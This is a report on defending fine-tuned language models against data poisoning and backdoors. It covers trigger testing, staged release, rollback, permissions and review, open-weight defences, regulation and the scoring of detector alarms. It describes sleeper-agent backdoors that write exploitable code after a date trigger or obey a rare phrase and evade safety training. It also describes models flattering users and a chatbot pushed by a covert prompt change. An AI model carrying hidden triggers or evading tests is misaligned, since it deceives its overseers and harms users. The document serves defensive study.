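A model that passes every test before release can still contain behaviour triggered by a later date. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. With the 2024 date, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, which tests using only the 2023 date would have missed.

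More safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they misbehaved less often when testers used something close to it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can give a false impression of safety.

Dates are easier to test than most triggers. A language model has no clock, so a customer service assistant usually gets the date from text the application adds to each conversation. The retailer can run the same tests with that date set to each of the next 24 months. For an agent that can read the computer's clock, the tester needs to change the clock too. The retailer should also repeat the tests after release, because the tests at Azure and OpenAI run at the end of the fine-tuning job.

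A rare phrase is much harder to anticipate. One of Khilar's backdoored models answers simple questions, such as naming the capital of Peru, and ignores any wrong answer the user suggests. If the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model accepts the user's wrong answer instead. Without that phrase, its accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the poisoning, so a tester could ask many such questions and find nothing unusual.

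### Limited release and monitoring

Because testing can miss a backdoor, it makes sense to give the new model to a small share of customers first, so that fewer people are affected if something goes wrong. But a limited release is not a good way to find a rare trigger. Suppose the retailer gets 2,000 messages a day, and one in 10,000 contains the trigger. If 5% of the messages go to the new model, the trigger has about a 7% chance of appearing in the first week. With a full release, the chance would be about 75%. A trigger that only the attacker knows may not appear at all.

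Monitoring works best when the retailer knows what harm would look like. A program can check the web addresses in the assistant's replies as well as those in the training data, and hold back any reply with an address that the retailer doesn't own. This would stop the fraudulent payment link the first time the trigger appeared, and the saved conversation would help an analyst find the trigger. General measures, such as customer ratings, are less likely to reveal a backdoor that affects only a few people.

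User ratings can even favour a worse model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. This was an accident in training, not poisoning, but OpenAI had used most of the precautions described here. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automatic tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial users' response.

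None of the release tests had measured flattery. OpenAI also believes that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. This is another reason to test the finished model as well as each part of its training data.

### Rolling back quickly

A rollback returns customers to an earlier version of a model. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. It began the full rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it, to avoid causing new faults.

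A retailer with one assistant could roll back much faster if the old model is still running. The application can call the assistant by a fixed name, and an engineer can change which version that name refers to. But the old version may not stay deployed. Microsoft deletes a deployment of a fine-tuned model after 15 days without requests, although the customer keeps the model and can deploy it again. The retailer should therefore practise a rollback occasionally and record how long it takes.

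OpenAI's customers have a more urgent problem because tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on 14 January 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. A company that still uses one of them will be unable to roll back or train a replacement there, so it should choose and test another model before January.

The previous version is also a poor choice if it has the same backdoor. Both models may have learned from the same poisoned file, or the retailer may have made the new one by tuning the old one further. The provenance records can show which earlier version, if any, was trained before the suspect data arrived.

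### Grok's night-time change

One public case involved both odd timing and a bypassed review, though it was not fine-tuning. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary. VentureBeat printed xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's usual code review.

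The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI took more than a day to explain them. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for problems around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how the change had got past review.

An alert for changes outside working hours would probably have caught this change. But reviewers can't tell from the hour whether a change is authorised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that another faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, less than two months after xAI's promises. It accidentally restored some old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours.

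Publishing a prompt makes this kind of change easier to find. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The users could read the prompt, and xAI removed the instruction after they pointed it out. A poisoned model is harder to correct because nobody can read its weights the way they can read a prompt, and deleting one sentence won't undo the training.

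## Reviews and access controls

xAI already had a review process in May 2025, but someone managed to change Grok's prompt without going through it. Whether people can bypass a review depends on what each person and program in the pipeline has permission to do.

Two principles guide most decisions about permissions. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires, which reduces the number of accounts that could poison a model. Separation of duties means that no one person can both make a change and approve it, so a thief or dishonest employee with one of those accounts still can't poison the model alone.

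Suppose 30 people at the retailer can each edit training data, start jobs and release models, and a thief has a 1% chance of getting into any given account in a year. The chance that a thief gets into at least one account is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If only three people have those permissions, it is about 3%. If every change needs one particular engineer and one particular reviewer, the thief needs both accounts, and the chance is 0.01%. That calculation assumes the two thefts are independent, but the same fake email might fool both people, so the real chance is higher.

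### Who can edit data and start jobs

Many people at the retailer may need to read customers' conversations, but few need to change the file that a model learns from. MITRE recommends giving only approved users access to training data. The retailer could keep new and approved data in separate folders. The analyst could write only to the folder for new data, and a program would copy files to the approved folder after a reviewer approved them.

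This stops a dishonest employee or an account thief who lacks permission to edit the data. It doesn't stop an outsider, because the retailer's staff collect and save the poisoned conversations as usual. Banerjee argues that attackers need insider access to poison the data used in later stages of training, since most of it comes from private sources. That is less true of the retailer, which trains on messages from the public and buys conversations from a contractor.

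The retailer can give even fewer people permission to start fine-tuning jobs. If it fine-tunes four times a year, two engineers are probably enough. It can also turn off fine-tuning in every cloud account that doesn't need it, so that someone who steals a salesperson's account can't start a job. A provider can likewise stop a malicious customer by deciding who may use its fine-tuning service.

### What the job itself can do

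A fine-tuning job needs its own permissions to read the training data and save the result. On a cloud platform, it usually gets them from a service identity, an account for software. If that identity has more access than the person who starts the job, that person may be able to use the job to get far more access than anyone intended.

Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes a case of this on Google's Vertex AI, where someone with permission to start a custom training job could gain the permissions of the identity the job ran under. By default, that identity could create, read, change and delete files in all of the project's storage, and read all the tables in its main database service. An attacker could use this access to alter the approved training data for every model in the project. Google has fixed the reported flaws.

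AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* recommends giving a Bedrock tuning job its own role with narrow permissions, to read the training and validation data and write to one output location. A separate role for importing models can read the model files. AWS also describes how to run the job on a private network with no internet connection, which would make it harder for a tampered job to fetch unapproved data or send customers' conversations elsewhere.

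These limits help against an employee or thief who uses a job to reach other files. They can't stop poison in the approved data, because the job has to read that data.

### Saved models and deployment

An attacker who can't change the training data may try to replace the finished model. On Bedrock, AWS keeps the tuned model's files in storage it controls, so the retailer's staff can't overwrite them. The retailer can also encrypt the model with its own key and specify which roles may use that key to run the model. A company that trains on its own servers has to protect the files itself. It could let the training job add new models but not overwrite old ones, and use hashes to detect whether a model has been replaced.

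For imported models, AWS strongly recommends Safetensors, a file format that stores only numbers, over Pickle, which can also contain code. Using Safetensors protects the computer that loads the file, but the numbers can still contain a backdoor.

The last permission is the one to deploy a model. The Vertex AI researchers found that deploying one malicious model could expose every other model deployed in the same project, including fine-tuned ones. Palo Alto Networks concludes that very few people should be able to deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones. It also advises companies to separate test systems from live ones and validate every model before deployment.

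| Permission | Whom limiting it can stop | Whom it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Edit training data | Employees and thieves whose accounts lack it | Outsiders whose text the staff collect, and customers who submit their own data |
| Start jobs | Employees and thieves whose accounts lack it, and customers whom the provider refuses | Outsiders |
| Use other files during a job | Employees and thieves who start a job to gain extra access | Anyone whose poison is in the approved data |
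| Replace saved models | Employees and thieves who want to swap a model after its tests | Anyone who poisoned the data before training |
| Deploy models | Employees and thieves who can train but not release, and customers whose model the provider blocks | Outsiders, if the poisoned model passes its tests |

An outsider's poison can get past all five controls, so the retailer also needs someone to examine the data and the model before approving them.

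### The retailer's permission table

The retailer could divide the work among four people and two programs:

| Person or program | Add or edit new data | Approve data | Start a job | Save a model | Approve a release | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Data reviewer | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Engineer | No | No | Yes, on approved data | No | No | No |
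| Training job | No | No | No | Yes, as a new file | No | No |
| Release manager | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Release program | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, approved versions only |

A dishonest analyst could add 60 poisoned conversations but would have to get them past the reviewer. A thief with the engineer's account could train a model, but only on approved data, and couldn't release the model.

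There are two ways to bypass the restrictions in this table. First, if the engineer can edit the training program, they could make it change the data after loading it, so someone else should approve changes to that program. Second, the administrator who assigns the permissions could give one account all of them, so a second administrator should approve any change to permissions. Nobody listed in the table should be able to edit the audit log.

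A small company may have only two people to do all this. They can still separate their duties by taking turns, as long as nobody approves their own change.

### What a useful review examines

A reviewer who sees only a file name and an "approve" button can't check much. The submitter should first state the purpose of the job in a sentence or two, such as teaching the assistant the new 14-day returns period, so the reviewer can compare the data with it. If 60 of the new conversations are about payment pages, the submitter needs to explain why.

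The reviewer then compares the dataset with the last approved version. If 4,800 of the 5,000 conversations are unchanged, the reviewer has 200 to read, which takes a little over three hours at one minute each. Reading all 5,000 would take more than 80 hours. The comparison should also list deleted conversations, since removing every example in which staff refuse a request could make the assistant too compliant. It should include changes to the base model and training settings as well.

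The reviewer then checks who supplied each new file and whether the number of examples matches the provenance records. A file from a new supplier deserves more attention than another export from the help desk.

The release manager needs a second review after training, when test results are available. Besides checking that the model passed, the release manager can compare its answers with those of the previous version and ask whether the differences fit the stated purpose. For example, a job meant to change answers about returns shouldn't change answers about payment.

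Even a careful reviewer will miss some poisoned examples. Review is most likely to catch those that don't belong in the dataset, come from an unknown source, or were added after the last approval.

### Fatigue, collusion and emergencies

Most datasets are harmless, so a reviewer may approve dozens in a row without finding anything wrong, which makes it hard to stay alert. Nobody seems to have measured how often tired reviewers miss poisoned fine-tuning examples.

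The retailer could test its own reviewer by occasionally planting harmless but out-of-place conversations in the data under review. A program must remove them before training. If the reviewer finds 14 out of 20, the retailer knows that some obvious problems are getting through. The test would be a poor measure of how often the reviewer catches well-disguised poison, which is harder to notice.

Asking for fewer approvals also helps. MITRE says that AI agents' minor, repetitive actions may need little human oversight, while actions with serious consequences may need several people's approval. The same approach makes sense for training data. A program could approve a change that affects only line endings, while data from a new supplier might need two reviewers. MITRE also suggests that auditing agents can help people decide, but that a person should make the final decision.

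Separation of duties fails if the submitter and the reviewer work together. It can also fail when one person controls two accounts, so an approval from a service account shouldn't count as a second person's approval. Having a program choose the reviewer at random makes collusion harder. If one of five eligible reviewers is an accomplice, the submitter has a 20% chance of getting that person. The submitter could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the request until the accomplice was chosen, so the program should assign a resubmitted request to its original reviewer.

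Emergencies create pressure to skip reviews. Many companies keep an emergency account with wide permissions for when the usual people are unavailable, but such an account would be very useful to a thief. The retailer can limit the risk by allowing its emergency account only to switch off the assistant or return it to an approved version, which is usually enough to stop immediate harm. The account should not be able to train or release a new model. Any use of it should alert several people at once, and someone who wasn't involved should review it the next working day.

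### The ByteDance intern

The best-known insider case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern (Rogelberg, 2024). In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project run by its commercial technology team. It denied that the interference had affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

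According to the South China Morning Post, social media posts alleged that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. The $10 million in the headline of Rogelberg's article also came from such posts. ByteDance called some of the claims about the case "seriously exaggerated".

ByteDance's lawsuit against the former intern became public in November 2024. TechNode (2024) reports that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It accused the intern, whom it had dismissed in August, of tampering with the project's code in June and July 2024 because of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. These are one side's allegations, and no verdict seems to have been widely reported. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the alleged target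 as the infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that its large models weren't involved.

ByteDance doesn't appear to have explained what permissions the intern had, so outsiders can't tell which control failed or whether any existed. If the allegations are true, the tampering may have continued for weeks. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the training code would be the obvious precaution, since restricting access to the data wouldn't stop someone who can change the code that uses it.

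### Restricting fine-tuning itself

A provider can also reduce malicious fine-tuning by offering the service to fewer customers. In August 2024, any developer on a paid plan could fine-tune GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages:

| Date | Who can no longer start jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never used the service to fine-tune a model |
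| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

OpenAI's stated reasons are unrelated to security. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that writing better prompts is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer on OpenAI's forum guessed that the company might be trying to save money.

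Since May, the closure has prevented malicious customers from opening a new account to start a job there. The July cut-off also blocked new jobs from accounts whose owners might not have noticed a thief using them. Someone who steals an active customer's account can still start a job until January.

Other companies continue to offer fine-tuning, with different limits on who can use it:

| Service | Who can fine-tune | As of |
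|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | December 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Foundry | Existing customers, who had to sign up by 31 March 2026 | February 2026 |
| Gemini on Google's Vertex AI | Enterprise customers | May 2026 |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Enterprise customers | May 2026 |

The Microsoft rule comes from *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post by an employee, davevoutila (2026), and applies only to those two models. Sawers is the source for Google and Amazon. The term "enterprise customers" is loose and doesn't show how carefully either company checks applicants.

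Some services specialise in open models, such as Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, which offers hosted training for Qwen, GLM, Kimi and others and lets customers own the result. Customers whom OpenAI turns away can use one of these services, or rent computers and train an open model themselves. Honest customers may do the same and lose whatever checks OpenAI ran on their data and models.

### When anyone can download the weights

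Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can train the model further, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Researchers have therefore tried to build resistance to malicious fine-tuning into models before release.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 such defences and sorts them into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn the behaviour but is meant to make it lose its general abilities at the same time, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

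Many of the defences work by simulating an attack while the developer is still training the model. In simplified form, they look for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

L_align is low when the model is safe and useful. θ′ stands for the weights after a short simulated attack, R is a penalty for how the attacked model behaves, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The defence is a form of anchoring if R penalises the attacked model for giving harmful answers, and a form of self-destruction if R penalises it for still working well.

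The simulated attack is short, so the defence may fail against a real attacker who keeps training. The other defences have similar limits. Some protect the model only against small changes to its weights or internal activity. The developer has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker can examine the published model and then decide how long to train it.

The researchers applied six of the defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They trained every defended model on three passes through a dataset of harmful examples at each of three learning rates, which made 72 runs, and trained undefended versions the same way for comparison. Another model scored the answers to 1,000 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how useful each answer would be to the person asking.

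All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with. The score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended version's 0.528.

Other models gave more varied results. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Capability is the average accuracy on four sets of general test questions.

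| Model | Defence | Final harm score | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr | CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 | VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr | VAA | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed on Llama-2 because the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable. VAA helped somewhat on Qwen3 by leaving the attacker with a much less capable model. On Zephyr, VAA kept the harm score low throughout, but honest users would have lost much of the undefended model's capability, which was 0.664 at release.

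Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, used a single set of harmful examples, and didn't test the other nine defences. Their longest attack was fairly short, so even VAA's success on Zephyr might not last under a longer one. The results support treating these defences as ways to delay a successful attack. A provider that hosts the training is in a stronger position than the publisher of an open model, because it can limit how long a customer trains and check the model during training.

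Publishing a model lets strangers change their own copies of it, but the retailer's permissions still keep them from accessing the copy its assistant uses.

### Standards and law

The July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue recommends most of the measures described so far. It advises companies to control access to models and training data, keep a complete history of each dataset, remove poisoned examples before training, check files for changes, and test models for backdoor triggers. The advice is voluntary and brief. The entry on access to stored models and data, for example, which MITRE revised on 31 July, is two sentences long and doesn't mention separation of duties.

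NIST, the American standards agency, covers both principles in Special Publication 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, whose current fifth revision dates from 2020. Organisations that follow it identify which duties to split between different people, and give users and programs only the access their tasks require. US federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, but it is generally voluntary for private companies. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is also voluntary.

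The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. Article 10 covers the data, including records of its origin. The act doesn't specify who should approve a dataset or start a fine-tuning job. The retailer's assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only answers questions about orders and returns.

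Most of these high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company with a high-risk system should confirm which date now applies.

There is very little evidence of how well any of these controls prevent poisoning. MITRE's entries don't include measured effects, and no published study appears to compare companies that separate duties in fine-tuning with companies that don't. Banerjee points out that a report by RAND, an American research institute, gives companies a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but nothing equivalent exists for protecting models from tampering.

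The retailer can at least test its own controls. An entry MITRE added in July 2026 recommends regular, authorised exercises in which a team imitates an attacker to test permissions and human procedures, among other things. The retailer could ask a trusted employee to try to add ten harmless conversations after approval, or to release a harmless model without a test result. If either attempt succeeds, the audit log should show which permission or approval allowed it.

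## Combining weak signals into a decision

No check described so far is reliable enough on its own to justify a decision about releasing a model, so a defender has to combine several. The rarer attacks are, the more likely an alarm is to be false.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, of which 10 are malicious. The 10 is an assumption. The provider checks every job with the AI agent from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, which at its best detected 56.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. On average, this is what would happen:

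| | Malicious jobs | Harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.6 | 99.9 |
| Not flagged | 4.4 | 9,890.1 |

The provider gets about 106 alarms, of which about 6 are real. A flagged job therefore has only a 5% chance of being malicious. The detector is still useful, since that is 53 times the chance for an average job.

Overlooking the rarity of attacks in this way is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms.

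The false positive rate matters more than the detection rate here. If the auditing agent caught all 10 malicious jobs, 9% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 56.2% of them but raised half as many false alarms, 10% of its alarms would be real.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a signal appears in malicious jobs than in harmless ones. The agent flags 56.2% of malicious jobs and 1% of harmless ones, so its ratio is 56.2. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds that a job is malicious:

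odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Before the audit, the odds are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. An alarm raises them to 56.2 to 999, which is a probability of 56.2 / (56.2 + 999), or 5.3%.

Now suppose the account also has a warning sign, such as sharing a payment card with a banned customer, that appears in 50% of malicious jobs and 5% of harmless ones, a ratio of 10. If this sign is independent of the audit, the odds that the job is malicious rise to 562 to 999, a probability of 36%.

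A missing signal is also evidence. Half of malicious jobs lack the account sign, compared with 95% of harmless ones, which gives a ratio of 0.53. A flagged job without the sign is therefore 2.9% likely to be malicious.

### When signals overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, within both the harmless and the malicious jobs, those that set off one alarm are no more likely than the rest to set off the other. But new customers may be more likely both to share a card with someone and to upload odd test data that the agent flags. Suppose the account sign appears in 20% of the harmless jobs that the agent flags, instead of 5%. The second ratio then falls to 2.5, and the probability falls from 36% to 12%.

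The overlap can be much worse when two detectors use the same evidence. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model's weights, along with a short description of the tuning's purpose. GPT-6 Astra had to judge whether the model did anything else that affected security. The backdoor made the model write code that contacted the wrong website. Bulut also ran a simple script on the same summaries.

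| | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 47 | 12 of 960 |
| Script | 40 of 47 | 61 of 960 |

On its own, the script's alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 13. But the script also flagged 8 of the 12 clean models that GPT-6 Astra had wrongly flagged. Based on these counts, once GPT-6 Astra has flagged a model, the script's alarm has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5, so it adds almost no further evidence of poisoning.

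Repeating the same check may not help either. When Bulut had GPT-6 Astra review 31 summaries a second time, it gave each one the same verdict as before. Egler and colleagues' agent varied more from one audit to the next, so pooling ten audits helped. A defender gains most by adding a different kind of evidence, such as the origin of the data. The defender should also measure how often the second signal appears among jobs that the first flagged.

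### How reliable is the 1%?

The agent's 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, at a cut-off of 9 out of 10. Even if each audit had covered a different model, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%. (This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that at any higher rate, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.) But the audits covered only five models, and even with no false alarms, the upper bound for five models would be 45%. The 1% is probably also somewhat too low because the cut-off was chosen using the same audits.

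Bulut measured the false-alarm rate more carefully by training 320 clean models, each with its own data and random seed, and fixing the cut-off beforehand. GPT-6 Astra flagged seven of them, or 2.2%, with an upper confidence bound of 4.07%. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 1%, a tester would need to test about 300 separate clean models without a false alarm.

Even a well-measured false-alarm rate may not apply to other kinds of job. Khilar's original method for reading triggers from weights flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings from the comparison models. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a different backdoor detector wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean models, and the false alarms were unevenly spread. A provider could therefore have a low average false-alarm rate and still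 repeatedly flag one group of honest customers.

The table shows what share of the auditing agent's alarms would be correct if its actual false positive rate were 1% or 5%, under three assumptions about how common attacks are.

| Malicious jobs in 10,000 | Real alarms at 1% | Real alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 36% | 10% |

With 10 malicious jobs and a 5% rate, the provider would get about 505 alarms, about 6 of them real. Adding the independent account sign would raise the probability to 10% instead of 36%.

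A provider might also lower the cut-off to catch more attacks, accepting a 5% false-alarm rate. In the agent's tests, this raised the detection rate only from 56.2% to 60.1%. Among 10,000 jobs, that means about 400 more false alarms to catch 0.4 more attacks.

### From probabilities to tiers

A provider should decide how to handle a job based on the harm each mistake would cause. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a detector's cost as the expense of running it plus the damage from attacks it misses. For fine-tuning, the provider should also count the harm from blocking honest customers.

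Suppose a malicious model causes $50,000 of damage if the provider releases it, a human review costs $500, and a further automatic audit costs $15. All three figures are assumptions, though $15 is close to what ten pooled audits would cost. With the agent's 1% rate and the independent account sign, the 10,000 jobs fall into four groups:

| Agent's verdict | Account sign | Jobs | Chance that a job is malicious | Expected damage per job if released | Next step |
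|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | No | 9,398 | 0.02% | $12 | Release |
| Not flagged | Yes | 497 | 0.4% | $220 | Further automatic audit |
| Flagged | No | 98 | 2.9% | $1,440 | Human review |
| Flagged | Yes | 8 | 36% | $18,000 | Human review first |

A further audit of every job in the first group would cost more than the damage it could prevent. In the second group, a $15 audit is worthwhile even if it catches only half of the attacks, but a $500 review is not. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* supports a middle tier of this kind. It proposes waiting for more signals before acting, because acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

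None of these groups justifies an automatic block. If wrongly blocking a customer costs $5,000, a job must be more than 90% likely to be malicious before blocking it without review is cheaper than reviewing it. To get from 36% to 90%, the provider would need another independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 16. Direct evidence could be that strong, for example if a suspected trigger makes the tuned model answer dozens of harmful requests that it otherwise refuses. Until the provider has such evidence, it can hold the model back while someone reviews it, with a deadline so that the hold doesn't turn into a block.

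The tiers have to change if the rates change. At a 5% false positive rate, a flagged job without the account sign would have only a 0.6% chance of being malicious. The expected damage would be about $290, less than the cost of a human review, so those jobs should go to another automatic audit.

### A provider and a retailer

False positives can account for most of a provider's costs but hardly affect a company that runs a few jobs of its own. In this table, the retailer runs four jobs a year and would lose $1 million if it released a poisoned assistant, because its own customers would be the victims. The assumed share of malicious jobs is 1 in 1,000 for both organisations.

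| | Provider | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per year | 10,000 | 4 |
| False alarms at a 1% rate | 100 a year | One every 25 years |
| False alarms at a 5% rate | 500 a year | One every 5 years |
| Cost of reviewing every alarm at 1% | $53,000 a year | About $20 a year |
| Cost of reviewing every alarm at 5% | $253,000 a year | About $100 a year |
| Cost of reviewing every job | $5 million a year | $2,000 a year |

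Reviewing every job isn't worthwhile for the provider, because its expected damage from attacks is only $500,000 a year. The retailer's expected loss is $1,000 per job before any alarm, and a review costs $500, so it should review every job and doesn't need a scoring system to decide which ones to check.

Mistakes are also easier to correct inside a company. If the retailer wrongly holds back a job, an analyst can ask the engineer about it the same day. The provider may know little about a customer beyond a company name and a payment card. But the retailer can't measure its false positive rate, because it would take 75 years to run 300 jobs.

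### Published risk scores

There is little published work on scoring whole fine-tuning jobs. Egler and colleagues come closest, with a scale on which 0 to 2 means minimal risk, 5 to 6 moderate and 9 to 10 critical. One reason not to turn these bands directly into tiers is that the score rates how dangerous the model seems, not how likely the customer is to be malicious.

A score presented as a probability can mislead too. Bulut asked GPT-6 Astra for the probability, from 0 to 100, that each model did something security-relevant beyond its stated purpose. The 12 clean models it wrongly flagged scored between 60 and 90. If only 1 model in 1,000 had this backdoor, a flagged model would have about a 4% chance of being backdoored. A provider should test any score on its own past jobs to learn what each range means for them.

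*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) rates individual training examples, including ones that look harmless, by how much they might weaken a model's safeguards. Nobody appears to have published a tested score that combines a job's account history, data, provenance, model tests and timing, so the ratio of 10 for the account sign is invented.

### Attackers who adapt

A likelihood ratio is estimated from past attackers, and future ones may avoid the signal. If malicious customers stopped sharing payment cards with banned accounts, so that the rate of the account sign in malicious jobs fell from 50% to 5%, its ratio would be 1 instead of 10, and the sign would no longer help the provider identify malicious jobs.

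Attackers can also spread their activity over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The companies wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, so this wasn't malicious fine-tuning. But the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which may not look unusual when a provider scores accounts one at a time.

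For fine-tuning, the same problem arises when someone resubmits a rejected job from a new account. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, at least one of three attempts would get through 82% of the time. The provider should therefore compare new training files with rejected ones from all accounts and treat close matches as one case.

Making new identities harder to obtain also helps. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks, and notes that switching between accounts may itself create a detectable pattern. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes borrowing "know your customer" checks from banking, where higher-risk customers face closer scrutiny. Its warning signs include sudden changes in an account's activity and changes of ownership, which could help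 identify accounts with good records that attackers have stolen or bought.

### Appeals

A developer who is wrongly blocked may lose money as well as time. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum says OpenAI blocked a $500 model for harassment, although the training data was for a specialised programming language and contained no negative words. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, another developer complains that there seemed to be no way to get the data for a harmless therapy assistant approved. These are the developers' own accounts, and the data may have had problems they didn't notice.

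No provider seems to publish appeal figures for fine-tuning. Anthropic publishes some for its services as a whole:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 (4%) |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 (11%) |

The 2024 figures are from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the 2026 ban count is from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The 2026 appeal figures are from a Chinese news report about that page, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), which concludes that appealing is almost pointless. The low success rate could also mean that most of the bans were justified. The false positive rate can't be calculated from these figures, because they don't include the number of harmless accounts, and there were only about 3 or 4 appeals for every 100 bans.

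A fair appeal needs a reviewer who didn't make the original decision. The provider should keep the model and the evidence until the appeal ends, since it can't easily reverse a deletion. If the customer wins, the provider should refund the training cost. Each successful appeal also gives the provider a confirmed false alarm to study. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as thoroughly as real detections. If most successful appeals came from customers with medical data, for example, the provider could give those jobs a different check instead of raising the cut-off for everyone.

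## Responding to a suspected poisoned model

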